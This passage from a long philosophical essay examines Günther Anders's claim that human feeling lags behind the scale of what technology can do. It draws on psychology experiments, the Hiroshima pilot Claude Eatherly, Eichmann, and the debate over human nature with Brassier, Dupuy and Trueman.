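The effect may not be real, though. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the experiments with about a thousand people and found no sign that an identified child attracted more money, so there was no effect for a lesson to correct. The difference between their groups explained almost none of the variation in donations (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 0.3 per cent). Their participants made only hypothetical donations, whereas those in the original study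 gave real money, which could matter.

In a related experiment, the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov reported in 2005 that identifying victims raised contributions only when there was a single victim. Majumder, Tai and colleagues repeated the experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024) and did not find this effect either.

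Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, do not strongly support the effect. Lee and Feeley pooled the research on identified victims in 2016 and found an average correlation of only 0.05. Maier and colleagues reanalysed their data and saw signs that researchers had published their successful studies and left the failed ones unpublished. Butts and colleagues pooled the research on compassion fade in 2019 and concluded that people tend to help less when more people are in need. Their average may have the same weakness, because it also depends on what researchers chose to publish.

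Maier and colleagues suggest that their participants were insensitive to scope. They offered about as much to one child as to many, which agrees with the results on birds. The present evidence supports the view that concern levels off, or grows very slowly, as numbers rise better than the view that it falls.

Donations are also an imperfect measure of feeling, because the two can change separately. *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* reports several experiments in which pictures and personal stories made people feel more but not offer more. In one, a letter from parents to a child who had died of cancer raised emotion but lowered offers. A method called unit asking, which first asks people what they would give to help one child and then what they would give to help the whole group, raised offers without making people feel more. So when donations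 stay flat, feeling may still have changed.

### Killing instead of giving

Almost all of this research is about helping strangers, but Anders wrote about killing them. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), a survey experiment by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, is much closer to his question. They asked Americans to imagine a war in which the president could either invade Iran, losing 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill two million.

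With 100,000 deaths, 56 per cent preferred the bomb. With two million, 48 per cent still did.

Anders's inverse ratio implies that support should have risen, because the larger massacre should have met less resistance. Support instead fell, but only slightly, when there were twenty times as many deaths. The participants were all equally far from the victims, so distance cannot explain the result, as it might when comparing a pilot with a man with a knife. The result is poor evidence for Anders's rule but quite good evidence for the weaker idea behind it, that beyond a certain point additional victims hardly affect how people respond.

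Even so, the respondents may have had reasons unrelated to the limits of feeling. Someone who puts American soldiers above any number of foreign civilians doesn't need the exact number of civilian deaths to decide, and neither does someone who rejects all nuclear attacks.

None of these studies compares different periods, either, so they cannot show whether the gap is growing, as Anders said it was. An Athenian in 400 BC might have offered the same amount to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000. If so, the experiments reflect a permanent limit of the human mind. That would still support much of his argument, but not his suggestion that modern life has made people less able to feel.

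### Whether extinction is uniquely bad

Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber came closest to testing apocalypse blindness itself. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that compares three futures: one with no catastrophe, one in which a catastrophe kills 80 per cent of humanity (99 per cent in Parfit's version), and one in which it kills everybody. Nearly everyone ranks them in that order, from best to worst. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was greater than the difference between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild civilisation and have descendants for millions of years.

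Most participants disagreed. In the basic version, fewer than a quarter thought that the step from 80 per cent dying to everybody dying was the bigger one. They wanted to prevent extinction, but did not think it uniquely bad.

The researchers then changed the story. When it was about zebras instead of people, somewhat under half of participants found extinction uniquely bad. The result was similar when the catastrophe sterilised people without killing anyone. When the researchers asked participants to bear the long-term consequences in mind, about four in ten found extinction uniquely bad. When they told participants that humanity, if it survived, would have a very long and much better future, about three quarters did.

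Anders thought that a million dead leave people cold, but the versions about zebras and sterilisation suggest that people do respond to mass death. When no people died in the story, more participants noticed the loss of the species itself. In the basic version, participants seem to have been so concerned with the billions of deaths that they overlooked the end of humanity. This is still a kind of blindness, but it comes from attention to the victims rather than a lack of feeling for them.

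The promise of a better future had the largest effect, which is closer to what Anders said about progress. He believed that people couldn't conceive of "an end without a kingdom", meaning an apocalypse with no better world after it. In the experiments, many participants saw how bad the end would be once somebody had described the better future they would miss, whereas Anders thought the nothingness should have been bad enough.

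But the majority were not necessarily blind. Somebody may consider Parfit's question carefully and conclude that the deaths of six billion people matter more than whether anyone is born after them. Philosophers also disagree about this. The change in the answers shows only that many participants had not thought about the distant future until the researchers brought it up.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later asked people in the United States and China how important it was to prevent human extinction. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?* reports that people wanted society to spend far more on prevention, but regarded it as one important issue among several. The typical American put the risk of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to be around 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority. This is a very good example of what Anders described, because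 these people know of a danger and put a number on it, yet rank it alongside other issues. Still, they are not indifferent, and they want much more done than governments do now.

### Climate change

Writers on climate change often turn to Anders. On Line Opinion argues that people know the facts yet feel little urgency, because no single driver makes the sea rise and nobody can feel the average temperature going up.

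Carbon dioxide emissions fit Anders's account of work even better than the bomb does, since hardly anyone who heats a house intends to change the atmosphere. There is also no single moment, like the dropping of a bomb, when someone could refuse to take part.

It is less certain that people feel little. In 2021 Hickman and colleagues surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 59 per cent said they were very or extremely worried about climate change. In 2024 Andre and colleagues published a survey of almost 130,000 people in 125 countries, in which 69 per cent said they would give 1 per cent of their income every month to fight global warming, although they thought far fewer of their compatriots would do the same. Their answers did not commit them to giving anything. But a commuter who worries about the climate may still drive to work because there is no bus, and picturing the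 melting ice more vividly would not change that.

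## Responsibility for effects that cannot be imagined

People usually accept ignorance as an excuse if it is not the person's own fault. A nurse who gives a patient the wrong drug is blameless if the factory mislabelled it, but not if the nurse never reads labels. This rule is hard to apply to the people Anders describes, who know what their work leads to but cannot grasp it. If they are incapable of grasping it, blaming them seems unfair, since nobody has a duty to do the impossible, but accepting that excuse would make the largest crimes the easiest to excuse.

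Anders examined this problem mainly through the cases of two men: an American pilot who felt guilty although hardly anyone blamed him, and an SS officer who admitted no guilt even when on trial for his life.

### The Hiroshima pilot

Early on 6 August 1945, Claude Eatherly, a 26-year-old Texan, flew a bomber called *Straight Flush* over Hiroshima to check the weather. He reported that the sky was clear enough, and he was on his way back to base when another crew dropped the bomb. At a briefing two days earlier, the crews had heard that the new weapon would destroy almost everything for miles, but not that it was atomic.

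In the 1950s Eatherly forged a cheque, held up cashiers without taking their money, tried to kill himself and kept returning to a veterans' hospital in Waco, Texas. Anders read about him in *Newsweek* in 1959 and wrote to him at once. *Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) contains the letters they then exchanged.

In his first letter Anders called Eatherly "guiltlessly guilty". He meant that people can now take part, like screws in a machine, in actions whose effects they cannot see and would never approve. He told Eatherly not to reproach himself for being unable to repent 200,000 deaths, because nobody could. But he wanted Eatherly to experience this failure every day, because he thought nothing else could replace repentance or keep people from doing such a thing again.

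Something close to being "guiltlessly guilty" happens in ordinary life. In the 1970s the philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver's friends would try to comfort him, but they would think less of him if he shrugged and finished his round. Eatherly could likewise have had good reason to feel terrible without deserving any punishment.

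Anders went further in January 1961, in an open letter to President-elect John F. Kennedy. He wrote that he would accept from nobody the objection that Eatherly had only followed orders and had not known about the bomb. Anders was a Jew who had lost friends in the gas chambers, and the people who ran them had used the same excuse. Yet in his first letter to Eatherly, he had excused him as a young man who lacked insight and could not have avoided what he did. The two letters are consistent only if ignorance excuses what Eatherly did in 1945 but would not excuse his doing it again.

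The hospital's doctors spoke of a "guilt complex", and Anders complained that they examined Eatherly's reaction and ignored the action he was reacting to. One of them told a friend of Anders's that Anders had a "Dreyfus complex", after the French officer whose wrongful conviction became a famous cause. Anders replied that, by this method, hungry people merely had a bread complex. But a man can have real cause for guilt and also be ill. By the book's own account, Eatherly had a nervous breakdown in 1943, after thirteen months of patrols over the South Pacific and two years before Hiroshima.

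Anders thought Eatherly committed his crimes because the public celebrated him for Hiroshima, and only offences that the courts would recognise could bring him the punishment he felt he had a right to. But in January 1961 a jury found him in need of treatment. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who wrote the preface to the letters, thought no unbiased reader of them could doubt Eatherly's sanity. One local reporter thought him probably the most intelligent person in the courtroom, but a colleague on the same newspaper gave readers the opposite impression.

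Others doubted the remorse itself. The American journalist William Bradford Huie argued in *The Hiroshima Pilot* (1964) that it was largely a legend that grew up after newspapers took an interest in Eatherly in the 1950s. Ronnie Dugger, who published a biography three years later, took the guilt more seriously. Anders also got some facts wrong. He told Kennedy that Eatherly had given the go-ahead for both atomic missions, but other crews flew the weather planes for Nagasaki.

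The letters do not settle the matter. In his first four, Eatherly does not describe the mission or the dead. He writes about disarmament, asks whether scientists might refuse to work on weapons, and reports that Bob Hope's company wants to film his life, which horrified Anders. Anders, not Eatherly, wrote of the screams of the wounded and the shadows of the dead. Later Eatherly did write about his guilt, and said that society could not accept it without recognising its own. According to a footnote, the editors added only small words and paragraph breaks, but even this altered the picture of Eatherly as a letter writer.

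Costello (2014), in *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*, studies how Anders tried to "frame and deploy" Eatherly as a moral example for the movement against nuclear weapons. The book's foreword, by the journalist Robert Jungk, gives reason to worry about using Eatherly this way. Jungk mentions a rumour that one of the Hiroshima pilots had entered a monastery. The man had in fact become director of a chocolate factory, but Jungk calls the rumour "more true than reality". In his 1956 book, Anders had treated as a classic witness a pilot in a monastery whom he had read about in American newspapers. That pilot may come from a version of the same story.

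This matters because Anders told Eatherly that, by keeping his conscience awake after serving as a screw in the machine, he had proved that people can do so. If Huie was right, Eatherly's case doesn't prove this. The claim that people *ought* to keep their consciences awake doesn't depend on whether Huie was right. Neither does the generosity of some thirty young women injured at Hiroshima, who wrote to Eatherly that they felt no enmity toward him and considered him a victim of war too.

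### The letter to Eichmann's son

Adolf Eichmann organised the transport of Jews to the extermination camps. *Nós, os filhos de Eichmann* (Garcia, 2024) recounts that he lived in Argentina after the war as Ricardo Klement, until Israeli agents captured him in 1960. He claimed to have been merely a little cog in the machinery. Anders told Kennedy that Eatherly was Eichmann's "antipode", because Eichmann used the machinery as a pretext for giving up his conscience, while Eatherly recognised it as a danger to his own.

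In 1964, two years after Israel executed Eichmann, Anders addressed an open letter, *We sons of Eichmann*, to Eichmann's son Klaus. He warned that anyone could become an Eichmann by working as a wheel in a machine without resisting or even being aware of it. In passages translated by Political Theology Network, he traced what he called the monstrous, mass killing carried out as industriously as factory work, to the whole world "transforming into a machine". Klaus therefore shared his inheritance with everybody, since all people were now children of Eichmann's world.

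This can easily sound like an acquittal. If the deed was too big for anyone's conscience and the machine had made everybody a part of it, Eichmann only did what others would have done in his job. In *Auschwitz and Hiroshima*, Traverso objects more generally that if Anders was literally right that technology had become the subject of history, there is no point in looking for human responsibility for Auschwitz, and guilt loses its meaning. Traverso thinks Anders himself avoided this conclusion, above all in his letters to Eatherly, but that his philosophy could still lead to it.

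Traverso also notes that Anders leaves out hatred. Anders believed that the killers no longer needed it, because they carried out murder as a job and had learned that no job is morally tainted by what it produces. Historians have since documented a great deal of hatred and fanaticism among the killers. Traverso thinks the genocide could not have happened without antisemitism, but that it also needed hundreds of thousands of people to do dull administrative tasks without asking what they were for.

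Anders's theory fits those people better than it fits Eichmann. At his trial Eichmann described watching Jews being forced into a gas van at Chełmno and arriving at a mass shooting near Minsk, so he had seen, on a smaller scale, the killing he was organising. In 1957, in Argentina, he told the former SS man Willem Sassen on tape that he would have been satisfied if the Germans had killed all 10.3 million Jews they had counted. He knew what his work was for and wanted it to succeed. A railway clerk who scheduled the trains would have been a much better example.

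Hannah Arendt, who reported on the trial, explained Eichmann by thoughtlessness, which she saw in his clichés and his inability to see anything from another person's point of view. The American Interest (2014) observes that people who think she called him a mere cog are confusing her with Stanley Milgram, the psychologist who tested how far ordinary people would obey orders to give electric shocks. Her explanation has different implications for blame than Anders's, because a thoughtless man could wrong a single neighbour and be at fault himself, whereas the Promethean gap affects everybody and opens only when deeds become very large. Arendt accordingly rejected the idea, close to the title of Anders's letter, that there is an Eichmann in each of us. But the tapes also pose a problem for her explanation. Altorf, in *Rereading Eichmann in Jerusalem*, notes that critics now concentrate on her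 portrait of Eichmann, and Lawtoo, in *The Case of Eichmann Restaged*, seeks a position between her "terrifyingly normal" man and the "fanatical National Socialist" described by the historian Bettina Stangneth.

### Noticing that one cannot imagine

Anders rejected the charge that the gap excuses perpetrators. He argued that someone who tries and fails to picture what his work will do learns that it is too big for him. This failure is a warning, so he can no longer say that he suspected nothing. In *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, Anders applies a similar standard to everyone. Because people know that what they do now affects distant generations, they commit "criminal negligence" when they act as if they did not know.

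Anders blames people for what they do once they reach the limit of their imagination. Similarly, a driver isn't to blame for failing to see through fog, but he is if he notices that he can't see the road and keeps driving at full speed. The railway clerk can meet this standard without picturing a gas chamber. He only has to notice that full trains keep going to a small place in Poland and coming back empty, and ask why.

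The comparison also reveals a weakness, because fog is easy to see, while by Anders's own account people often don't notice the gap. Only someone already trying to imagine the effects gets the warning, and Anders has to explain what would make that person try. The obvious answer is a number or a rumour they have heard, or the sight of the empty trains. Anders thought little of such bare knowledge, but his reply to the excuse depends on it.

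The warning also sounds far too often. A minister who changes the pensions of forty million people cannot picture what this will mean for them, even if the change is a good one. If failing to imagine the effects were a reason to stop, governments could do almost nothing. The failure is a reason to look again and to ask people who will feel the effects. Looking again at the hydrogen bomb may be enough to convince somebody that he should have no part in it, but his reason is then what the bomb does, and his failure of imagination only prompted him to think about it.

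### Stretching the imagination

In the *Commandments* Anders told his readers to widen their "moral fantasy" by force until they could grasp what they were doing. He arranged his advice as a series of thoughts to have on waking. The first is the word "Atom", because no one should begin the day believing that the world is stable. The next is that the end of the world would be our own work and that we don't know what we are doing. Anders then tells readers to widen their sense of time until they regard people of the distant future as neighbours, and to find the courage to be afraid. Political Theology compares these efforts with the spiritual exercises of Ignatius of Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits.

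The advice makes sense only if feelings can grow. Anders thought they could, because he believed that feelings, like everything else human, have a history. Music, for example, can give listeners feelings they have never had before.

The campaign against the British slave trade is a good example. In 1788 abolitionists published a plan of the slave ship *Brookes*, and a later version showed 482 people packed side by side below deck. It horrified many people who had known for years that the trade existed. A few years later, one campaigner estimated that about 300,000 Britons had given up sugar grown by slaves. Religion and politics also contributed a lot, but large numbers of people did come to care about strangers they would never meet.

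There is some experimental evidence too. In 2013 Helen Weng and colleagues had volunteers practise compassion for half an hour a day, while a comparison group practised thinking more calmly about their own troubles. After two weeks, the compassion group spent nearly twice as much of their own money to help a stranger whom another player had treated unfairly. The study had only 41 participants. It suggests that people can learn to feel more for a single victim, but it didn't test whether they can learn to feel for a hundred thousand.

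Carl Trueman, in his review for Public Discourse, objects that the exercises have no content. He finds Anders's appeal to feeling too vague and close to a sheer act of will. His reason is that Anders says the right reshaping of the imagination by definition cannot be described, and that the attempt is what counts.

Trueman is partly right. Ignatius tells someone meditating on hell to see the flames, hear the wailing and smell the sulphur, and Anders's book on the bomb offers nothing so definite, though the *Commandments* do at least tell readers what to think about and when. Anders's inability to describe the feelings at the end of the process is also no great fault, since nobody can describe grief to a child who has never lost anyone. A more serious problem is that neither Anders nor his readers could tell whether an exercise had worked. Someone who wakes up every morning for a year and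 thinks "Atom" may have enlarged his imagination or just got used to the word.

Even a successful exercise in enlarging the imagination may not make people better. Propagandists enlarge it too, for instance by describing in detail what an enemy will do to their audience's children. Anders wanted people to picture the victims of their own actions. That is safer, but it means the choice of subject makes the exercise moral.

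On 20 November 1983, the American television film *The Day After* offered this kind of exercise to about 100 million people, who watched a nuclear attack on Kansas City and saw the survivors slowly die of radiation. William Adams and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the broadcast and found little change in their political opinions. They asked about opinions rather than conduct, and one evening is little training, but Anders would surely have hoped for a larger effect.

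Ronald Reagan saw the film at Camp David a month before the public did. He wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed", and concluded that the country had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. A campaigner for disarmament could have been just as depressed by the film, and would have drawn the opposite conclusion about the deterrent. People who are moved by a vivid picture of a disaster have a reason to prevent it, but they still have to work out how.

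Fear sometimes changes what people do. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled more than a hundred papers on frightening messages, many of them about health, and reported in 2015 that such messages influenced attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they included advice on what to do about the danger. A smoker who sees a photograph of a diseased lung can throw away his cigarettes that evening. Anders also wanted his readers to be afraid, but he told most of them much less about what they could do.

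### Counting instead of feeling

The psychologist Paul Bloom would oppose these exercises. In *Against Empathy* (2016) he compares empathy to a spotlight, which falls on one person and leaves everyone else in the dark. People feel more empathy for those who are attractive or nearby, and their empathy does not reflect how many people are suffering, as the experiments on numbers of victims also suggest. Bloom thinks people do more good when they care about others from a certain distance and work out what would help the most.

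This is a strong argument when the question is how to help. A health minister choosing between two vaccines should compare the numbers, and grieving over one child would not help her choose. Bloom also warns that people who take on the pain of others wear themselves out. Eatherly may be an example. If the book's account of him is true, he lost his marriage and his freedom partly because of remorse, and Anders still told him that his panic was almost a proof of moral health.

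But counting helps only if somebody has first decided that the deaths matter. In 1945 Robert McNamara, who was very good with numbers and later became the American secretary of defence, analysed how efficiently bombers were attacking Japanese cities. In the documentary *The Fog of War* (2003) he said that he and his general had been "behaving as war criminals". The Nazis also counted their victims carefully. Bloom doesn't deny that the deaths have to matter to people first, since he wants them to keep their compassion and give up only the habit of feeling what others feel.

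Bloom and Anders are also partly answering different questions. Bloom is mostly concerned with choosing among ways of doing good, whereas Anders wanted feeling to stop people from taking part in something terrible. A military planner needs arithmetic to tell one estimate of the dead from another, but a person can refuse to help burn a city without knowing which estimate is right.

### Refusing the product

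Anders condensed his commandments into a single rule, that people should have and use only those things whose built-in principles they could adopt as their own. He adapted it from Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want as a law for everyone. Anders argued that people now deal with one another through devices, and so treat each other as the devices do. He wanted an official in charge of atomic weapons to examine the weapons rather than his conscience, because he could search his conscience and find nothing very wicked there.

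Landmines are an example of what Anders meant. The soldier who buries a mine may have no cruel intentions, but it can blow up anyone who steps on it, including a child, even decades later. Good intentions don't make the mine less dangerous, so it makes sense to judge the mine itself as well as how an army uses it. More than 120 governments did so in 1997 when they signed a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

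The rule works much less well for things with many uses. Ammonium nitrate can fertilise wheat or blow up a building, so having it doesn't imply any single principle. Anders also overreached when he dismissed the idea that countries built the bomb only as a deterrent. He wrote that there had never been an article whose whole use lay in not being used, but lifeboats are a counterexample, since a ship's owner buys them hoping nobody will ever need them. His better point was that the United States had already used the bomb twice.

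Refusing products also means refusing to make them. Eatherly suggested that scientists could paralyse the armed forces by withdrawing their work, and Anders replied that he was in touch with some of the eighteen German physicists who had spoken out against atomic armament in 1957. In a 1963 essay he considered a "product strike", in which workers would swear an oath like the one doctors take and refuse to make certain things.

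The usual objection to refusing is that somebody else will do the job. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American bomb project in 1944, when it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. He took no further part in the work, but it continued without him, and his refusal saved nobody in Hiroshima. Similarly, no single household that gave up sugar could have changed the slave trade. The people who gave it up could achieve something only because so many of them refused together and because they also petitioned Parliament, which banned the British slave trade in 1807.

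### Leaving it to institutions

Perhaps, then, we should rely on laws and treaties where imagination fails. A law against torture, for example, protects a prisoner even from guards who feel nothing for him. Paul Slovic, who helped carry out the research on fading compassion, made this case about genocide in a 2007 paper. He argued that if moral feelings fail when the number of victims is large, we cannot rely on them alone and have to rely more on moral argument and international law.

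Anders agreed with much of this. In July 1959 he wrote to Eatherly that most people refrain from killing annoying neighbours because they fear breaking a taboo, not because they love humanity. He concluded, in a passage printed in Eatherly and Anders, that campaigners had to create a situation in which even people "without imagination" would behave as if they were acting for moral reasons. He wanted physicists who worked on the bomb to feel that everyone around them disapproved. This is quite far from the idea that each person must learn to feel on the scale of his deeds. It is also more practical, because a taboo needs only some people with imagination to start it and the rest to go along.

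Still, Anders had good reasons not to leave everything to institutions. Governments built the bomb, and Eichmann's department was also an institution. Eatherly wrote in his first reply that people would have to reconsider their willingness to hand responsibility for their actions to a party, church or state. *Vertrauen, Verständnis, Freundschaft oder* (2018) treats the whole correspondence as the two men's attempt to find out how much political power to act they could recover.

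People sometimes ignore the rules that exist. In March 1968 American soldiers murdered hundreds of civilians in the Vietnamese village of My Lai, although their army's laws forbade it. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and had the villagers flown out. His feelings led him to protect people whom the army had failed to protect. But Thompson was flying low enough to see people lying in a ditch, which Eatherly could not have done from several miles above Hiroshima.

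Treaties also last only as long as governments want to keep them. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave the treaty banning landmines because they feared Russia. Anders worried that governments could likewise abandon an agreement to abolish the bomb.

In the 1980s Anders lost patience with peaceful protest. In a controversial imaginary interview, he argued that the nuclear threat had created a state of emergency in which violence counted as self-defence. Costello covers this endorsement of violence in the last chapter of his study. It is difficult to reconcile with Anders's own warnings, because someone who takes up violence for this reason has to trust his own picture of its consequences, and Anders had spent thirty years telling people that they could not trust such pictures.

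## Whether the argument presupposes a fixed human nature

Anders partly meant that human beings are obsolete in the way a 1990 road map is obsolete once people have built new roads. Obsolescence in this sense requires no theory of what maps or human beings really are. But he also thought it was a disaster that people had fallen behind the things they make, and a mistake for them to be ashamed of it. He therefore seems to have had in mind some idea of what human beings are that machines spoil, even though as a young man he had argued that human beings have no fixed nature.

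### A stranger in the world

Anders first presented this negative anthropology in a lecture to the Kant Society in Frankfurt, which he sometimes dated to 1929 and sometimes to 1930. He lost the German manuscript on his way into exile, but a French journal published two essays based on it, the second of which was "The Pathology of Freedom" (1936). Both are in a Spanish edition, *Acerca de la libertad* (2014), credited to Günther Stern (Anders), Stern being his birth name.

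Anders began by comparing people with animals. According to Bolin (2024), in *Unworldliness*, he thought an animal needs nothing that it cannot already find in its world. A migratory bird, for example, hatches knowing its route, while a human baby has weak instincts and has to learn from experience what its world is like. Anders put this as a paradox, that the a posteriori is the a priori character of man. In other words, the only thing settled about people in advance is that they have to learn the rest from experience.

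He then derived human abilities from this lack. Because people are not tied to what is in front of them, they can imagine what is absent, deny what is present, and lie. No world suits them, so they build one, and later they can build a different one. There was therefore no original human life for houses and laws to depart from. "Artificiality is man's nature", he wrote. *Pathological Existence and Freedom of Technology* traces Anders's idea of technology to the same source, since people who live as strangers have to produce what they need to survive.

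For Anders, being free meant being a stranger, not cut out for anything in particular. He called this a pathology because of the distress it causes. Someone who could have been anybody finds that he is this one person, with these parents, and can find no reason for it. Anders called this the shock of contingency, and it includes the shame of not having created oneself. He described two ways of living with the shock. The nihilist can't get over the fact that he might have been anyone. The historical person gradually identifies with his own life through what he remembers and does, although this keeps the panic away only for a while.

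The contrast with animals is too sharp, since many songbirds have to learn their songs and young chimpanzees learn to crack nuts by watching their elders. Anders himself gave it up. The introduction to *Acerca de la libertad* recounts that he decided it was megalomania to set one species against countless others as if the others were all a single animal. He also remarked that people no longer measure themselves against bees and crabs, because people now live among light-bulb factories and radios. But he never gave up the idea that humans have no fixed place in the world.

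### Two readings of the complaint

On an essentialist reading of Anders, machines violate a fixed human nature. Most of the support for this reading comes from the shame essay. Anders called human engineering dehumanising, and thought that a person who offers himself for it claims a right that nobody has. Babich's essay for the Hannah Arendt Center quotes another passage that supports this reading. Anders says there that "Become the one you are", once advice to people, has become the maxim of gadgets, which ought to do whatever they can do. As advice to people, it makes sense only if a person already is something he can live up to. In a later passage, translated by Bolin, Anders complains that industry looks for exploitable material in everything, "even in man", as though man should have been the exception.

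On a relational reading, the problem is a mismatch among people's faculties, whatever those faculties happen to be. This is how Anders defines the Promethean gap. Similarly, a mechanic can tell that a lorry with a powerful new engine and its old brakes is dangerous without knowing what makes something a lorry. The reading also fits Anders's remark that he had nothing against altering the body, and his belief that feelings have a history and can grow.

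Bolin supplies further evidence for the relational reading. If artificiality is human nature, every human world is artificial, so it is hard to see how Anders could call the modern one "false". Anders answered that a world is false for people when it consists entirely of things that belong to others. He wrote that it would be cynical to say that the foreign forced labourers in Hitler's Germany still lived in a "world", because for them it was only things. Here the relation between people and the things around them is false, and a change in who owns those things might correct it. Bolin also denies that Anders was nostalgic for an authentic self that existed before television.

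The essentialist can reply that having no fixed place *is* the human essence. Christian Dries, whom Bolin follows on this point, describes the industrial revolution as the negation of Anders's negative anthropology, because it gives humans, who had no fixed place, a definite one as machine parts. Machines then wrong people by giving them a nature, as when an air force cadet trained to make one movement at one altitude becomes about as specialised as the migratory bird.

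This version reconciles the young Anders with the old one, but it leaves him little ground for complaint. If people can become anything, they can also become machine parts. A pianist who plays scales for six hours a day narrows herself too, and nobody calls her dehumanised. If the cadet's case is worse, it must be for another reason, for example that the aircraft's design determines what he has to become, whereas the pianist chose the piano.

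Anders's account of shame fits the essentialist reading, and his account of the gap fits the relational one. But even his criticism of shame doesn't require a theory of human nature. To show that T. was mistaken at the exhibition, Anders only has to argue that machines cannot look down on him, because they want nothing and nothing can go well or badly for them. His father's distinction between persons and things is enough for that. The distinction doesn't require a person to have particular abilities or a particular kind of body, so it would still hold if human bodies changed.

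### The made and the given

In "Prometheanism and Its Critics" (2014), an essay in Mackay and Avanessian's anthology *#ACCELERATE#*, the philosopher Ray Brassier defends the ambition that Anders feared. He defines Prometheanism as the claim that there is no reason to assume a predetermined limit to what people can achieve or how they can transform themselves. He argues mainly against the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who had criticised plans to improve human performance by combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science.

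Brassier's text never mentions Anders, but Dupuy knew his work. Dupuy's essay, which Brassier attacks, lists Anders's 1956 book among its references. In another paper, Dupuy cites Anders alongside Arendt and applies their ideas to both the atomic bomb and these new technologies. He calls the bomb a technology of death and the new ones technologies of life, but writes that the difference "makes no difference", which he considers the most remarkable feature of our time.

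Dupuy does not believe in a fixed human nature either. Like Arendt, he speaks of a human condition, a mixture of what people are given and what they make. People can reshape much of what shapes them, but he wants them to respect the "fragile equilibrium" between the given and the made. He thinks that pain, disease and death will always be with us, and that people cannot make sense of them if they only want to get rid of them. He also worries that people who come to regard their minds as mechanisms will no longer know what purpose redesigning them should serve.

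One of his illustrations almost exactly reverses the Promethean shame of T., who was troubled at not having been made. A magician makes a Golem, an artificial man, who is troubled at having been made and immediately asks his maker to destroy him because he has brought disorder into creation.

Brassier asks why the disorder should be bad, since the story doesn't say. His argument against Dupuy runs roughly like this:

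1. Critics of Prometheanism say that people must respect a balance between the given and the made.
2. They cannot say where the balance lies, except by pointing to facts such as birth, suffering and death.
3. These facts set no fixed limit, because people have already got rid of much suffering that was once unavoidable.
4. People have found meaning in suffering and death, but it does not follow that life would be meaningless without them.
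5. The balance could bind us only if someone had ordered the world, and nobody did.
6. So upsetting the balance is not in itself an objection to anything.

The third and fourth steps are hard to reject. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and life did not lose its meaning when doctors eradicated the disease. Brassier answers the worry about purposes by saying that reason is the ability to make rules and be bound by them. People can keep that ability even if they turn out to be complicated mechanisms.

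The first premise applies to Anders only on the essentialist reading, where he calls it presumptuous to remake a human being. Even there, Brassier has found an inconsistency more than a settled view, because Anders also said that nothing is good just because it exists. On the relational reading, the premise does not apply. Anders thought that people's feelings, like the things they make, are partly products of history, so the Promethean gap is not between something made and something given.

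The second premise is more damaging because a parallel premise applies to the gap. Anders never said how much feeling would be enough to match a hydrogen bomb. But people can recognise a mismatch without knowing what a perfect match would be, just as they can tell that a shoe pinches without knowing their size. A military planner who adds 30,000 deaths to his estimate and then goes to lunch feels too little on any plausible measure.

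The next two premises hardly affect Anders, who never argued that people need pain or death to give their lives meaning. He had accepted the fifth long before Brassier wrote. As a young man, he held that the world could do perfectly well without human beings and that they had no assigned role in it.

Brassier and Anders are also closer on human engineering than one might expect. Brassier wants people to set their own rules, so he has reason to disapprove of both T., who would gladly have let somebody else design him, and the cadet, who takes his aims from an aircraft.

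The real disagreement begins after the sixth step. Brassier adds that the disturbing results of human ingenuity are no objection to the urge "to foresee and control". That is defensible for bridges, because engineers learn from the ones that collapse, but not for a mistake that leaves nobody alive to learn from it. Brassier also says that all progress is savage, but that some savageries are better than others and people have to tell them apart. Anders claimed that people become worse at telling them apart as the savagery grows. This is a psychological claim, so finding hidden theology in the critics of technology does not refute it.

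At the end of the essay, Brassier says that reason can "remake the limits of the imagination", which is nearly what Anders told his readers to attempt. ArtReview (2014) called the essay excellent but complained that it "can't quite explain who the future is going to be for". When Brassier asks what we can make of ourselves, "we" means the whole species, but in practice the people who do the remaking may be as different from the people they remake as an air force is from its cadets.

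### Does Anders need a metaphysics?

In his review for Public Discourse, Carl Trueman makes the opposite criticism, that Anders needs "a proper metaphysics of human nature and personhood". If we knew what human beings are and what they are for, we could judge whether an invention helps or harms them as human beings. Trueman thinks that only Christianity can supply this metaphysics, and that Anders could not use it because he had no faith.

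Trueman and Brassier both think that binding limits depend on God. Brassier concludes that there are no such limits, while Trueman concludes that Anders should have believed in God. Neither leaves much room for someone who finds a technology intolerable without thinking that it breaks a rule of creation.

The bomb is a counterexample to both. One can object to killing everybody in a city because those people want to live and have done nothing to deserve it. A believer may add that they bear the image of God, but an atheist has a good objection without this.

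A shared metaphysics doesn't settle hard cases either. In 1983 the American Catholic bishops accepted nuclear deterrence for the time being, under strict conditions. Four years later John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez, Catholic philosophers who agreed with the bishops that human beings have a nature, argued in a book that deterrence was immoral.

Anders had his own reasons for declining what Trueman offers. Bolin reports that he came to see theories of human nature as a tool for people who wanted to fix what humans are in order to control them. This was a reasonable worry for a Jew who had fled Germany in 1933. But denying human nature can also serve control, because a ruler who believes that people have no nature may feel free to mould them into anything he likes. Anders also complained, in a passage quoted in *Acerca de la libertad*, that European philosophers had always taken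 what distinguishes a thing from others to be its essence. Only humans build hydrogen bombs, for instance, but nobody would call that their purpose. This is a fair warning, though Trueman could reply that he is asking about the purpose of human life, not what sets people apart from animals.

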